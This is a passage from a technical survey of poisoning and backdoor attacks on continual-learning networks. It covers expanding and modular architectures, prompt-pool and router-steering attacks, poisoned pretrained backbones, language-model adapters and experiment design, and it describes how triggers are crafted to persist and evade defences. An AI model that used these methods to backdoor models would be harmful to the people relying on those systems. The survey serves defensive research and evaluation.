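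How much a new task inherits depends on how similar the tasks are. Rusu and colleagues trained a column on the video game Pong and then a second one on altered versions. For a mirror-image version, the second column reused the early and middle visual layers but had to relearn most of the final hidden layer. For a zoomed version, it reused only the earliest layer, apparently a single feature. An attacker who wanted a trigger to spread to later tasks would therefore do best to plant it in early layers. The PBTO attack in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* also anchors its trigger there.

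Nobody seems to have tested forward contamination in these networks. The closest measurement is the traffic-sign test by Gu and colleagues, in which a backdoor still added 8.6 percentage points of error after partial retraining on another country's signs. The effect is modest and comes from a single transfer between two very similar tasks.

### Using up the free weights

A poisoned task could also harm later ones by taking more than its share of the network. If task $i$ keeps a fraction $q_i$ of the weights that are free when it arrives, the fraction of the whole network still free after $t$ tasks is

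$$F_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i)$$

The two cases below assume a network with a million weights. In the first, each task keeps half of the free weights. In the second, a poisoned task 2 keeps 80% of them, and the other tasks still keep half.

| Task | Kept, normal | Still free, normal | Kept, task 2 poisoned | Still free, task 2 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
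| 2 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 125,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 4 | 62,500 | 62,500 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 31,250 | 31,250 | 12,500 | 12,500 |

Every task after the poisoned one gets 40% of the weights it would have had without the poisoning. If task 2 kept all the available weights, the later tasks would get only their output layers.

Mallya and Lazebnik's results without an attack suggest how much damage losing free weights could do. They started with an image network of about 134 million weights and kept half for the first task and a quarter of the free weights for each later one, which left 67, 50 and then 37 million free. The error on a dataset of car models was 16.0% when it was the second task, 18.3% when it was the third and 19.9% when it was the fourth, so each loss of a quarter of the free weights raised the error by about two percentage points. With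 no free weights left, only a new output layer could be trained for the task, and the error on cars when they trained only that layer was 56.4%.

An attacker who can only alter data cannot directly change the share of weights PackNet gives each task, because the developer sets the pruning percentage. The attacker would have to make a task so hard to compress that the developer decided to prune less. De Lange and colleagues note that this explicit allocation limits the number of tasks, but it also limits how many weights one poisoned task can take.

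HAT is more exposed because it adjusts each task's share automatically. It adds a penalty to the loss for every unit that a task uses and earlier tasks did not. The penalty per unit is $c/U$, where $c$ is a constant and $U$ is roughly the number of unused units. With Serrà and colleagues' default of $c=0.75$, using a new unit adds 0.00075 to the loss when 1,000 are free and 0.0075 when 100 are free. A task that used many units early on would thus leave fewer for later tasks and raise the penalty for each. When Serrà and colleagues set HAT to compress single tasks as far as it could, handwritten digits needed 1% of the network and the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 needed 21%, so the data clearly affect the share.

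No one has tested whether poison could inflate a task's share of the network without attracting attention. Memorising images with inconsistent labels might take many units, but accuracy on that task would probably suffer, and HAT lets the developer monitor how much of the network is in use. The attack would block learning on later tasks. Backward transfer would not reveal this harm, because the old tasks lose nothing. Wołczyk and colleagues propose a measure of forward transfer that could detect it, $(A-A_b)/(1-A_b)$, where $A$ is the area under a task's learning curve and $A_b$ is the area for a network that learns the task alone. If $A_b$ is 0.6 and poisoning an earlier task cuts $A$ from 0.8 to 0.7, forward transfer falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

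Progressive networks don't run out of weights because they add a new column of weights for each task, but this makes the network larger. When every new column connects to all the earlier ones through full-sized connections, the number of lateral weights grows with the square of the number of tasks.

### The nearest evidence

There seems to be no published study of poisoning attacks on PackNet, HAT or progressive networks, so both freezing arguments remain predictions. Guo and colleagues excluded expanding architectures from their backdoor study but tested the Latent Task Backdoor, planted in the first task, on XdG. The table compares accuracy on ordinary images with and without the attack.

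| Data | Network | ASR | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of digits | CNN | 94% | 94% | 91% |
| Pairs of digits | ResNet18 | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| Scrambled digits | CNN | 90% | 83% | 82% |
| Scrambled digits | ResNet18 | 92% | 84% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 pairs | CNN | 88% | 86% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 pairs | ResNet18 | 82% | 86% | 78% |

The backdoor persisted under gating, but its 82% ASR was the lowest of any method in the study's main test.

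XdG was also the only method they tested on text. They split 20 newsgroup topics into ten tasks of two and trained a network on top of BERT, a pre-trained language model. In the first task, they added the words "Ray Lankford" to the end of 10% of the sentences about hockey and labelled these "baseball". The ASR averaged 93.4% over the ten tasks and was lowest after the last one, at 85%. But Lankford was a baseball player, so even a clean model might sometimes classify a hockey sentence with his name as baseball. The study doesn't report how often that happens, so this rate can't be subtracted from the ASR.

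These results only partly test the backdoor argument, because its main condition is that weights are frozen, and XdG doesn't freeze them. Later tasks can change any weight between their active units, including weights the backdoor uses. If the weights had been frozen, the ASR on text should have stayed level. Its low of 85% is consistent with gradual overwriting, though other causes could also explain it. The attacker was also unusually strong and chose neurons for their importance to the task, which may explain the high rates more than the gating does. The results provide no evidence about induced forgetting, because the attacker poisoned the first task.

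Guo and colleagues include these results in their average for regularisation methods. However, Masse and colleagues present gating as a complement to methods that stabilise weights, and gating alone adds no penalty to the loss. The average therefore combines the only evidence on task-specific masks in Guo and colleagues' study with results from a different kind of method.

Most robustness research on networks with task-specific weights concerns altered inputs at test time. *SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) trains a hypernetwork that generates separate classifier weights for each task from a short task code. It certifies a prediction for an image if the correct class has the highest score under every possible change of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel. This protects a trained model against small input changes, but it gives no assurance about poisoned training data, and a visible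 patch may change pixels by much more than $\varepsilon$.

SHIELD gives each task its own weights but does not freeze them. The hypernetwork that generates them is shared by all tasks and keeps changing, and only a penalty limits changes to its output for old tasks. Krukowski and colleagues prove that an old prediction keeps its certificate if later training changes each class score by no more than half the original margin. Poisoning that causes larger changes could void the guarantee, which could not happen if the weights were frozen. Khan and colleagues attacked seven other continual learning methods at test time, none of which isolates weights.

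### Deleting a poisoned task

Isolation also helps the defender. With EWC and replay, tasks share the same weights, so removing one poisoned task may mean retraining the whole model. With PackNet, a developer who identifies the poisoned task can set its weights to zero and delete its output layer. Older tasks never used those weights, so they would work exactly as before. Deleting the most recent task would affect no other task, and its weights would become free again.

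Deleting a task does more damage when more tasks were trained after it, because later tasks use its weights. In the worked example, task 5 uses 968,750 weights, of which 26% belong to task 2 and only 3% to task 5 itself. If task 2 had taken 80% of the free weights, it would supply 41% of the weights that task 5 uses. Deleting a task that took too many weights therefore does more damage. Mallya and Lazebnik found that a newly trained task could lose 50% or even 75% of its weights without much increase in error, but those were its smallest weights, whereas deleting a task removes the large weights that survived pruning.

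Repairing the later tasks would require retraining on their data, which the developer may no longer have. If the poisoned task came first, every other task depends on it.

HAT and progressive networks make it easier to estimate in advance how much removing a poisoned task's weights would harm later tasks. HAT's masks show which units each later task shares with the poisoned one. In a progressive network, a developer can add noise to one column and measure how much the new task's performance drops, a method Rusu and colleagues devised to study transfer. In their Pong tests, a frozen column trained on a related game raised the average score to 209% of a fresh network's, compared with 134% for a frozen column of random weights, so cutting off a useful column could substantially lower performance on later tasks. Keeping the column and deleting only its output layer would preserve that performance,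 but the later columns would still receive any features that respond to the trigger.

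## Networks that add modules and choose among them

PackNet, HAT and progressive networks train most or all of their weights on the tasks themselves. Many newer methods start from a large pre-trained network, called a backbone. They freeze it before the first task and train only a small module for each new task. If the modules also stay frozen after training, the arguments about freezing apply to them too. But these methods usually have to choose a module for each input without a task label, and every module depends on a backbone that the developer did not train.

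### A frozen backbone and a small module

Keyu Lin, Fei Ye and colleagues use a typical design in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, from September 2026. Their backbone, a vision transformer, turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $F(x)$, its features. The module for task $i$, called an expert, has one small layer $g_i$ and a classifier $c_i$, and it predicts

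$$c_i\big([F(x);\,g_i(F(x))]\big)$$

where the semicolon joins the two lists. The backbone has about 86 million weights and each expert about half a million.

Other methods add adapters, which are small trainable modules inside the backbone, or prompts, which are learned vectors fed to the backbone along with the image. L2P, the first continual learning method to use prompts, keeps a shared pool of them, each with a learned key. It runs an image through the frozen backbone, picks the prompts whose keys are most similar to the resulting features, and runs the image again with those prompts. Later tasks can change prompts that earlier tasks also use, so the pool isolates tasks less strictly than frozen experts do.

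With separate experts, the program needs a rule for choosing one. Confidence routing runs every expert and uses the one that gives any class the highest probability. Distance routing stores the average features of each class and uses the expert whose task contains the nearest average:

$$i^*=\arg\min_i\,\min_j\,\|S_{i,j}-u(x)\|$$

Here $u(x)$ is the image's features scaled to length 1, and $S_{i,j}$ is the average for class $j$ of task $i$, scaled in the same way.

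### Where a backdoor can sit

| Location | What the trigger does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Module | Makes one expert, adapter or prompt produce the attacker's label | Some of one task's training data, or a chance to supply the module |
| Router | Sends the input to a module that suits the attacker | A trigger that changes the experts' confidence or the input's features |
| Backbone | Changes the features that every module receives | A chance to supply the pre-trained weights |

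An attack can use these locations together. Suppose one expert classifies cats and dogs, another classifies cows and horses, and an attacker has poisoned the second to output "cow" for any image with a patch in the corner. For a cat picture with the patch, the clean expert gives "cat" a probability of 93%, but the poisoned expert gives "cow" 99%. Confidence routing selects the poisoned expert, so one poisoned module causes errors on another task's images.

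Distance routing can prevent this. If the cat picture's features are 0.4 from the cat average and 0.9 from the cow average, a patch that moves them by less than 0.25 cannot make the cow average the nearest, so the picture goes to the clean expert. But a horse picture with the patch still goes to the poisoned expert, which labels it "cow".

### An expanding network trained on poisoned tasks

Lin and colleagues tested their network in class-incremental learning on CIFAR-10 (five tasks of two classes), CIFAR-100 (ten tasks of ten) and Tiny-ImageNet (twenty tasks of ten). They poisoned 5% of the training images in every task, using BadNets, the Latent Task Backdoor or Gao and Liu's CBACL. All three attacks changed the labels of the poisoned images to a target class. The replay methods in the comparison stored 500 examples.

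The most reliable results come from a test of BadNets on CIFAR-100, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds:

| Version | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate (ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| DER++ (replay) | 42.9% | 35.8% |
| Expanding network, no defence | 89.9% | 27.5% |
| Defence, no separate experts | 35.0% | 0.10% |
| Expanding network, data filter only | 91.4% | 0.14% |
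| Expanding network, full defence | 91.2% | 0.08% |

Separate experts more than doubled accuracy compared with DER++, but lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by only 8 points, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. Filtering the data removed nearly all of the backdoor, with or without separate experts. As expected, freezing did not remove the need for clean data. The test did not measure how long a backdoor survives clean training, because every task contained poisoned data.

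An ASR of 27.5% is also lower than one might expect when the attacker has poisoned every expert's training data. The frozen backbone may be part of the reason, because an expert can respond to a patch only to the extent that the backbone's features capture it, whereas a network that trains all its layers can learn to detect the patch. Lin and colleagues did not compare frozen and trainable backbones.

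### How the defence filters, relabels and routes

The filter first sets aside every image whose label does not belong to the current task. For each remaining label, it divides the images into two clusters by their backbone features. It keeps the more spread-out cluster and treats the compact one as suspicious, on the assumption that a shared trigger gives images similar features. If the smaller cluster holds more than 35% of the images and the class is not unusually large, the filter keeps both clusters.

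The first rule may have caught a large share of the poisoned images. Lin and colleagues used class 0, which belongs to the first task, as the target in one of their diagnostic tests. If they also used one fixed target in the main tests, the poisoned images in nine of the ten CIFAR-100 tasks were labeled with a class outside their task, and the program could reject them without examining the images. An attacker could avoid this check by choosing a target class within each task.

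Clustering then matters only in the task that contains the target class. On CIFAR-100, that task has 5,000 training images, of which 250 carry the trigger. About 25 of these already belong to the target class, so roughly 475 clean images and 250 triggered ones have the target label. Because the triggered images come from ten classes, they would vary more than the clean images if the trigger barely affected the backbone's features, and the filter would keep the wrong cluster. The low ASR suggests that this did not happen with a white patch. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that subtler triggers, or an attacker who knows about the filter, might defeat it.

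The program next trains the new expert on the images it has kept, for five passes. It then tries to recover the suspicious images by giving each one the label that the most confident expert predicts. It accepts this label only if the image's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for the class average. The gradient here is with respect to $w_y$, the classifier weights for the new label $y$, and for the usual classification loss it is

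$$\nabla_{w_y}\mathcal{L}=(p_y-1)\,h$$

where $h$ is the classifier's input and $p_y$ is the probability it gives to $y$. Since $p_y-1$ is always negative, the angle between two such gradients equals the angle between the two inputs $h$. Apart from rounding errors, the gradient test is therefore a test of whether the image's features resemble the class average. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing the two measures directly. How strict the test is does matter: on CIFAR-10, a strict threshold kept the ASR near zero, while the loosest one allowed 2.7%.

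A final pass trains the expert on the kept and relabelled images together. The program recalculates the class averages from both groups and uses them for distance routing. A separate test on CIFAR-100 added the steps one at a time:

| Steps included | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 55.7% | 3.22% |
| Filter and five warm-up passes | 61.8% | 1.19% |
| Filter, warm-up and relabelling | 90.7% | 1.47% |
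| All of these, with distance instead of confidence routing | 90.2% | 0.07% |

If the test used all 9,900 test images from classes other than the target, changing the routing cut successful attacks from about 146 to about 7. This supports the idea that a trigger can steer images to an overconfident expert. But the filter had already removed most of the poison. Distance routing might help much less if every expert had learned the trigger, because even the correct expert would then give the attacker's label.

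Relabelling raised accuracy by 29 points in the step-by-step test but made almost no difference in the three-seed test. The version without relabelling used confidence routing in the first test and may have used distance routing in the second, which could explain part of the gap.

### Replay methods change places

The main comparison used one seed and shows how unstable the results for replay are. The table gives accuracy on clean images, followed by ASR, both under BadNets. DER here is Dark Experience Replay, the predecessor of DER++.

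| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER-ACE | 93.1% / 52.1% | 58.8% / 0.8% | 64.7% / 1.0% |
| GEM | 93.7% / 47.2% | 75.3% / 2.5% | 81.3% / 2.9% |
| DER++ | 94.7% / 33.6% | 33.0% / 40.7% | 72.5% / 22.1% |
| A-GEM | 87.6% / 14.2% | 31.6% / 44.9% | 49.3% / 46.5% |
| DER | 93.8% / 13.1% | 31.3% / 45.1% | 66.7% / 28.2% |
| Expanding network, full defence | 99.1% / 0.4% | 90.9% / 0.1% | 91.2% / 0.2% |

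The five replay methods rank in exactly opposite order of vulnerability on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ER-ACE, for example, was the most vulnerable on CIFAR-10 and the least vulnerable on CIFAR-100. Vulnerability also depends on the attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, the Latent Task Backdoor reached an ASR of 68.1% against ER-ACE, while BadNets reached only 1.0%. A single figure for the vulnerability of replay would therefore mean very little.

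Some of the high ASRs may not reflect backdoors. If the attacker uses the same target label in every task, that label keeps appearing while the other old labels become rare. A model could learn to predict it whenever the right answer is unclear, whether or not the image has a trigger. On CIFAR-100, the three methods with an ASR above 40% had accuracies below 34%, compared with 40% to 47% after clean training. Lin and colleagues don't report how often the clean models assign triggered images to the target class, so there is no baseline to subtract from the ASRs.

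The reported attack success rate seems to exclude images that truly belong to the target class. Otherwise even a perfect model would have a rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10, and the paper's model had 0.4%.

The replay methods also received less training, with one pass over each task's data, while the proposed method received five warm-up passes and a joint one. More training might have raised the replay methods' accuracy and perhaps their ASRs. Chance differences between runs may be large. DER++ scored 33.0% on CIFAR-100 in the main comparison but averaged 42.9% in the three-seed test, with a standard deviation of only 1.3 points.

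Several entries look doubtful. On Tiny-ImageNet under CBACL, DER++ and a method called AFLC have the same accuracy (54.17%) and the same ASR (43.91%). On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of DER++ rose from 39.8% to 61.8% when the data was poisoned with the Latent Task Backdoor. That attack normally requires control over training, which the attacker lacks when the defender filters the data and trains the expert, so the version that Lin and colleagues defeated was presumably weaker than the original.

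### A backdoor in a pool of prompts

*Attack On Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, AAAI 2025) presents an attack designed for learners that use prompts. The attacker has black-box access and no control over the labels. They add a faint pattern to at most 25 images of the one class they supply, or 0.1% of the training data for ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions of 200 kinds of object. At test time, they add the same pattern at three times the strength.

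Nguyen, Tran and Ho set three requirements for the trigger, and each addresses a different way in which the attack could fail.

The trigger must work on classes whose training data the attacker has never seen. The attacker trains a substitute prompt learner on a public dataset plus the attacker's own class, then adjusts the trigger until the substitute assigns images carrying it to that class. Nguyen, Tran and Ho argue that prompts work by mapping the backbone's existing features to new labels, so a trigger that makes the model select the wrong prompts should also do so on unfamiliar images. In one test, images with the trigger were most similar to the key of the prompt that clean images matched least.

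The pattern also has to keep working after later training. The attacker alternates between improving the pattern and further training the substitute model's prompts, for up to ten rounds, so that the pattern works on a series of changing models. Narcissus, an older attack without this stage, began with a high attack success rate that dropped sharply as new tasks arrived.

The third requirement is that the trigger should work only on a poisoned model. The usual softmax loss keeps raising the target's score until it exceeds all the others, which can produce a pattern that works on any model, poisoned or not. Nguyen, Tran and Ho used a sigmoid loss, whose gradient for the target's score $s$ is $\sigma(s)-1$. If the target's score is 4 and one other class's is 8, the softmax gradient is about −0.98, so training keeps raising the target's score strongly. The sigmoid gradient is only about −0.02,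 regardless of the other class's score.

In a test of this requirement on unpoisoned models, patterns made with the softmax loss still had attack success rates of 34% to 97%, while those made with the sigmoid loss had a rate of 0%.

The table gives the ASRs on ImageNet-R when the attacker supplied a class in the first task. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Learner | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
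|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| DualPrompt | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2% | 96.6% | 71.3% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about one percentage point. Two variants of L2P and DualPrompt gave similar results, and one of them had an ASR of 100% on a dataset of bird photographs. With L2P and ten tasks, the ASR rose with the number of poisoned images, as it should for a real backdoor, from 0% with none to 92% with five and 99.6% with 25.

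These results show that even a small module can hold a backdoor. The backbone was frozen, so the backdoor could only be in the prompts, their keys and the classifier, and it lasted there through as many as 19 later tasks. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) similarly reports that poisoned training data could reliably plant backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are compact sets of weight changes for language models that people share online. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) confines a backdoor to a new adapter and then merges it with a clean one, which lets the attacker adjust the backdoor's strength. Both papers study shared adapters, and neither trains a model on a sequence of tasks.

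The attacker in the prompt experiments knew less than most attackers but guessed well. Its substitute learner copied L2P's settings and used the same pre-trained backbone as five of the six victims. The sixth, HiDe-Prompt, used a different backbone, and the ASR against it was still at least 93.8%.

Two standard defences, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, did not detect the attack. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,200 stored images left the ASR at 97% or more. Feature shift tuning, which resets the classifier and pushes its weights away from their old values, reduced the ASR to zero but cut accuracy from about 62% to between 54% and 57%. It also requires storing images from every task, which many prompt methods are meant to avoid.

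### Steering the router

The prompt attack suggests a weakness in distance routing. L2P chooses its prompts by comparing frozen features with stored keys, much as Lin and colleagues choose an expert by comparing them with class averages. The triggers that Lin and colleagues tested were not designed to move the features towards a particular average. An attacker who can download the same backbone could design a trigger that does this, even before the victim starts training. Blending prompts may have made CODA-Prompt harder to steer. It mixes all its prompts instead of picking a few, and it had the lowest ASR of the prompt learners. Nguyen, Tran and Ho think the clean prompts diluted the attack. But CODA-Prompt still had an ASR of 98.2% with five tasks, so any protection from blending was slight at first.

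Research on mixture-of-experts language models provides more direct evidence that a trigger can exploit a frozen router. Their router sends each piece of text to a few of many experts, which are trained together rather than one task at a time. *BadMoE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) identifies experts that the target task rarely uses and finds trigger words that make the router select them. It then fine-tunes those experts and the attention layers to give the attacker's output, leaving the router unchanged.

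If the fine-tuning changes each chosen expert's output by at most $\Gamma$, its direct effect on the layer's output is at most

$$\|\Delta h\|\le \Gamma\,m$$

where $m$ is the share of the routing weight that goes to the altered experts. If ordinary text gives them 2% and triggered text 60%, the trigger raises this limit thirtyfold. That is how altered experts can leave normal behaviour almost untouched. The ASR was above 98% for most combinations of model and task. Removing the little-used experts eliminated the backdoor but badly damaged performance on unrelated tasks.

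Other attacks on these models tamper with the routing. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) ties triggers to particular paths through the experts, and *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) trains only the router, so that triggered text goes to experts the attacker chooses. In a continual learner, an expert for an old and now uncommon task would be a natural target for the *BadMoE* approach, but none of these three attacks involves sequential learning.

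An attacker could also try to cause forgetting through the router, without using a trigger or changing any old weights. Suppose the average features of cats and horses are 1.0 apart, and a later task includes cat pictures labelled "horse". If these make up a share $\rho$ of the pictures with that label, the horse average moves towards the cat average, and the boundary between the two classes lies about $(1-\rho)/2$ from the cat average. With a share of 5%, the boundary moves only from 0.5 to 0.475. With 50%, it moves to 0.25, and many ordinary cat pictures would go to the horse expert. An attacker who supplies a whole class could place its average almost anywhere.

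Lin and colleagues found almost no forgetting in their tests, but none of their attacks was designed to cause it. Their filter might remove mislabelled cats if they formed a compact cluster, but there is no obvious reason it would reject a new class that resembles an old one.

### Poisoned backbones

A backdoor in the backbone reaches every module, including those the developer later trains on clean data, so deleting a suspicious module would not remove the backdoor. But the attacker has to make the backdoor work with modules that don't yet exist.

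*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) plants a backdoor in a pretrained backbone by imitating the victim's prompt training. The attacker trains a prompt on data similar to the victim's, fine-tunes the backbone so that the prompt and a white patch together produce the target label, and then repeats both steps. The victim downloads the backbone, freezes it and trains a new prompt on clean CIFAR-10 images. With a ResNet50 backbone, the attack success rate was 98.7%, compared with 12.4% for a clean backbone with its own prompt. Without a prompt, the patch had no measurable effect on a ResNet18 backbone's original task, so testing the backbone alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

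The poisoned backbone even looked like the better choice, because the attacker had trained it on images similar to those in CIFAR-10. The victim's accuracy on that dataset was 91.0% with the poisoned backbone and 51.6% with the clean one. When Yang and colleagues prepared a backbone with photographs of faces, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 79%, but accuracy fell to 11.5%, so nobody would have used the model. The attacker therefore needs a reasonable idea of the victim's task. In a long sequence, guessing one task correctly might be enough, but Yang and colleagues tested only single tasks.

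Freezing the backbone makes this kind of attack easier. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) cite an older attack that hides a backdoor in layers the attacker expects the victim to freeze. Its ASR was 99% when the victim froze those layers and 0% when the victim fine-tuned every layer. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a robot-control model. Backdoors in the parts that fine-tuning hardly changes kept an average ASR of 95.3%, compared with 10.8% for backdoors in the parts it changes most.

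Training the backbone isn't a reliable defence either. Jin and colleagues designed their attack to survive fine-tuning of the whole network. The attacker trains the backbone on a likely future task along with the backdoor, then trains it to suppress the attacker's label. The trigger then appears harmless until the victim's fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor. In one test, the attacker and the victim used different collections of aerial photographs, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning on clean data was 94.1%.

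Jin and colleagues also report a stricter success rate, which leaves out images that truly belong to the target class and counts only cases where the trigger changes the model's answer to the target. Their attack scored 87.5% on this measure. In a test on tissue slides with only two classes, where the target was "no tumor", the older attack scored 57.0% on the ordinary measure and 1.9% on the stricter one. Including the target class in the ASR can therefore make an attack look far more successful than it is on tasks with two classes.

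For language models that learn several tasks in turn, the closest evidence comes from the P-Trojan experiments by Cui and colleagues. They planted a backdoor in a sentiment-classification task before releasing the model. A user then fine-tuned the model on clean sentiment data, followed by programming and mathematics problems. These are the results for a model with 1.5 billion weights:

| Method used for the later tasks | ASR | Sentiment accuracy | Programming accuracy |
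|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained, no replay | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| All weights trained, sentiment data replayed | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

Replay and freezing both preserved the backdoor along with the original skill, even though the replayed examples were clean. P-Trojan is designed to benefit from this by matching gradients. An ordinary BadNets trigger in the same model stopped working after the clean sentiment training, and replaying clean data later did not restore it.

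## Experiments that would compare the methods

Each published comparison leaves out one of the three families of methods or changes several variables at once. Kluss and Bunzel tested no regularisation method, and Guo and colleagues left out expanding networks and adjusted their attack for replay. Abbasi and colleagues tested EWC and replay in different incremental settings. Six controlled experiments on standard image benchmarks, such as CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, could separate the explanations that these studies confound.

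### A common set-up

Each comparison of the families needs at least four learners: plain sequential training, EWC, experience replay (ER) and PackNet. Plain training shows which effects would occur in any network that learns tasks in sequence. The four should share one code base, network design, task order and training procedure. *BackdoorBench* (2024) ran 11,492 pairings of attacks and defences in a single framework because differences in set-up had made earlier comparisons unreliable.

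Small differences in experimental setup can greatly change how well an attack works. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reran published attacks on ordinary image classifiers. When the victim trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, a standard practice, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. BrainWash's effect also varied with the network. It added about 30 points of forgetting to the regularisation method ANCL on a ResNet18, but only about 11 points on a different network.

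The attacker should have the same access to every learner. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, one attack succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's feature extractor, and 8.5% of the time when the victim used an unfamiliar one.

Two attacks with the same percentage of poisoned data may not be equally strong. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, success rates didn't consistently rise or fall. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports a success rate of 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25, in a single-seed test. Researchers should therefore report the number of poisoned examples, their share of the task and their share of the target label. They should also define "poison rate", which in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and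 Continual Learning Approach* means the share of data stored in the buffer, not the share of labels flipped.

The poisoned task should come at the same point in each sequence. BrainWash added about 16 points of forgetting to EWC when Abbasi and colleagues poisoned the 10th task, and about 12 when they poisoned the 20th.

All learners should also be tested in the same incremental setting. EWC barely works in class-incremental learning, and PackNet needs a task label, so a comparison of all three families has to be task-incremental. Class-incremental tests can compare replay with expanding networks that have a router.

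The methods should be compared at similar clean accuracy, because a poor model can look secure. In a test of network intrusion detectors in *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), an undefended model had a low attack success rate (ASR) only because it was a weak classifier. The review *SoK* (2025) recommends giving each defence the same tuning effort, and continual learning methods need equal tuning too. Clean accuracies will rarely match exactly, so an experimenter could run EWC with several penalty strengths and ER with several buffer sizes, then compare the damage from the attack where their clean accuracies overlap.

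### Baselines, seeds and budgets

Every learner needs a clean run and a run with random noise of the same size as the attack. For backdoors, two more controls are useful. One adds the trigger to the same number of images but keeps their labels correct, and the other gives those images false labels but no trigger. If the second control does as much harm as the attack, the false labels are causing the harm, not the trigger. The experimenter should also measure the clean model's attack success rate (ASR) on images with the trigger and subtract it from the attacked model's ASR.

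A single run can mislead, and so can three. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) trained ordinary classifiers with five seeds. For three attacks, the ASR varied by less than half a percentage point, but for the fourth it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. In *When Does Trust Help?*, a gap that looked statistically significant with three seeds disappeared with six.

If the ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, its average has a standard error of 5.8 points over three runs and 3.2 points over ten. Testing more images on the same trained model does not reduce this error. It helps to pair each poisoned run with a clean run that has the same starting weights and task order, so that the poison is the only planned difference. The task order should then vary between pairs. Kluss and Bunzel ran ten attacked and ten clean simulations for each case, but they had no time to vary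 the task order.

The experiments need to report results after every task. Lin and colleagues calculated their main figures only after the last task, so readers cannot tell from them whether a backdoor faded or the model never learned it.

Memory budgets also need a common unit. A buffer of 500 CIFAR images takes about 1.5 megabytes uncompressed. Ten experts, each with half a million weights, take about 20 megabytes in total at four bytes per weight, enough to store about 6,500 images. Lin and colleagues rightly count their experts, class averages and stored gradients as memory use, but they limited the replay methods to 500 images. A fair comparison would include a replay method with the larger memory budget and report the training time of both methods.

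### Matched and adapted attacks

A matched attack gives every learner the same poisoned data. It tests whether an attacker who doesn't know the victim's method can still succeed. An adapted attack uses knowledge of the method, so it better measures how much harm that method allows.

Research on altered test inputs offers guidance here. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that existing attacks may fail against a new defence because nobody has tuned them for it. Trying an adaptive attack is not enough to show that a defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences that had already gone through adaptive evaluations. They conclude that adaptive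 attacks always need careful tuning and cannot be automated.

An experimenter should allow the same number of trial runs for attacks on replay-based and architecture-based methods, and report the attempts that failed. If no attack succeeds within those runs, the method may still be vulnerable to one that wasn't tried.

One recommendation from this research needs changing for poisoning. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests trying several attacks and counting the best one for each test image. That makes sense when the attacker can choose a new attack for every image. A poisoner has to commit to one set of training data. If $s(a,i)$ is 1 when attack $a$ succeeds on test image $i$ and 0 otherwise, the relevant figure for $n$ images is

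$$\max_a\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(a,i)\qquad\text{rather than}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a\ s(a,i)$$

Suppose two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images. The first formula gives 50% and the second gives 100%, a rate that no single poisoned model achieved. The experimenter should choose the best attack on one set of seeds and measure it on another, so that a lucky run doesn't decide the result.

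Several attacks cannot go unchanged to all three families:

| Attack | What it requires | Obstacle to a matched test |
|---|---|---|
| Biased choice of replayed examples | Control over the replay sampler | EWC and PackNet replay nothing |
| Flipped buffer labels | Write access to stored examples | EWC and PackNet store none |
| Poisoned generative replay | A generator that learns from the poisoned task | The data can go to any learner, but only a generator can separate triggers from false labels |
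| Latent Task Backdoor | Control over one task's training | It alters a different share of neurons in each family, and PackNet would prune the network afterwards |
| BrainWash | The victim's current weights | The learners' weights differ, so noise made for one does not fit another |
| Attacks on routing | A router | Learners with a single shared classifier have none |

Sharshar and colleagues note that their attack on the replay sampler does not apply to methods without a buffer, and that researchers rarely report an attack's budget, visibility and impact together. If researchers reported all three, readers could compare attacks that require different access without putting the attacks in a single ranking.

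### Experiment 1: one poisoned task for all families

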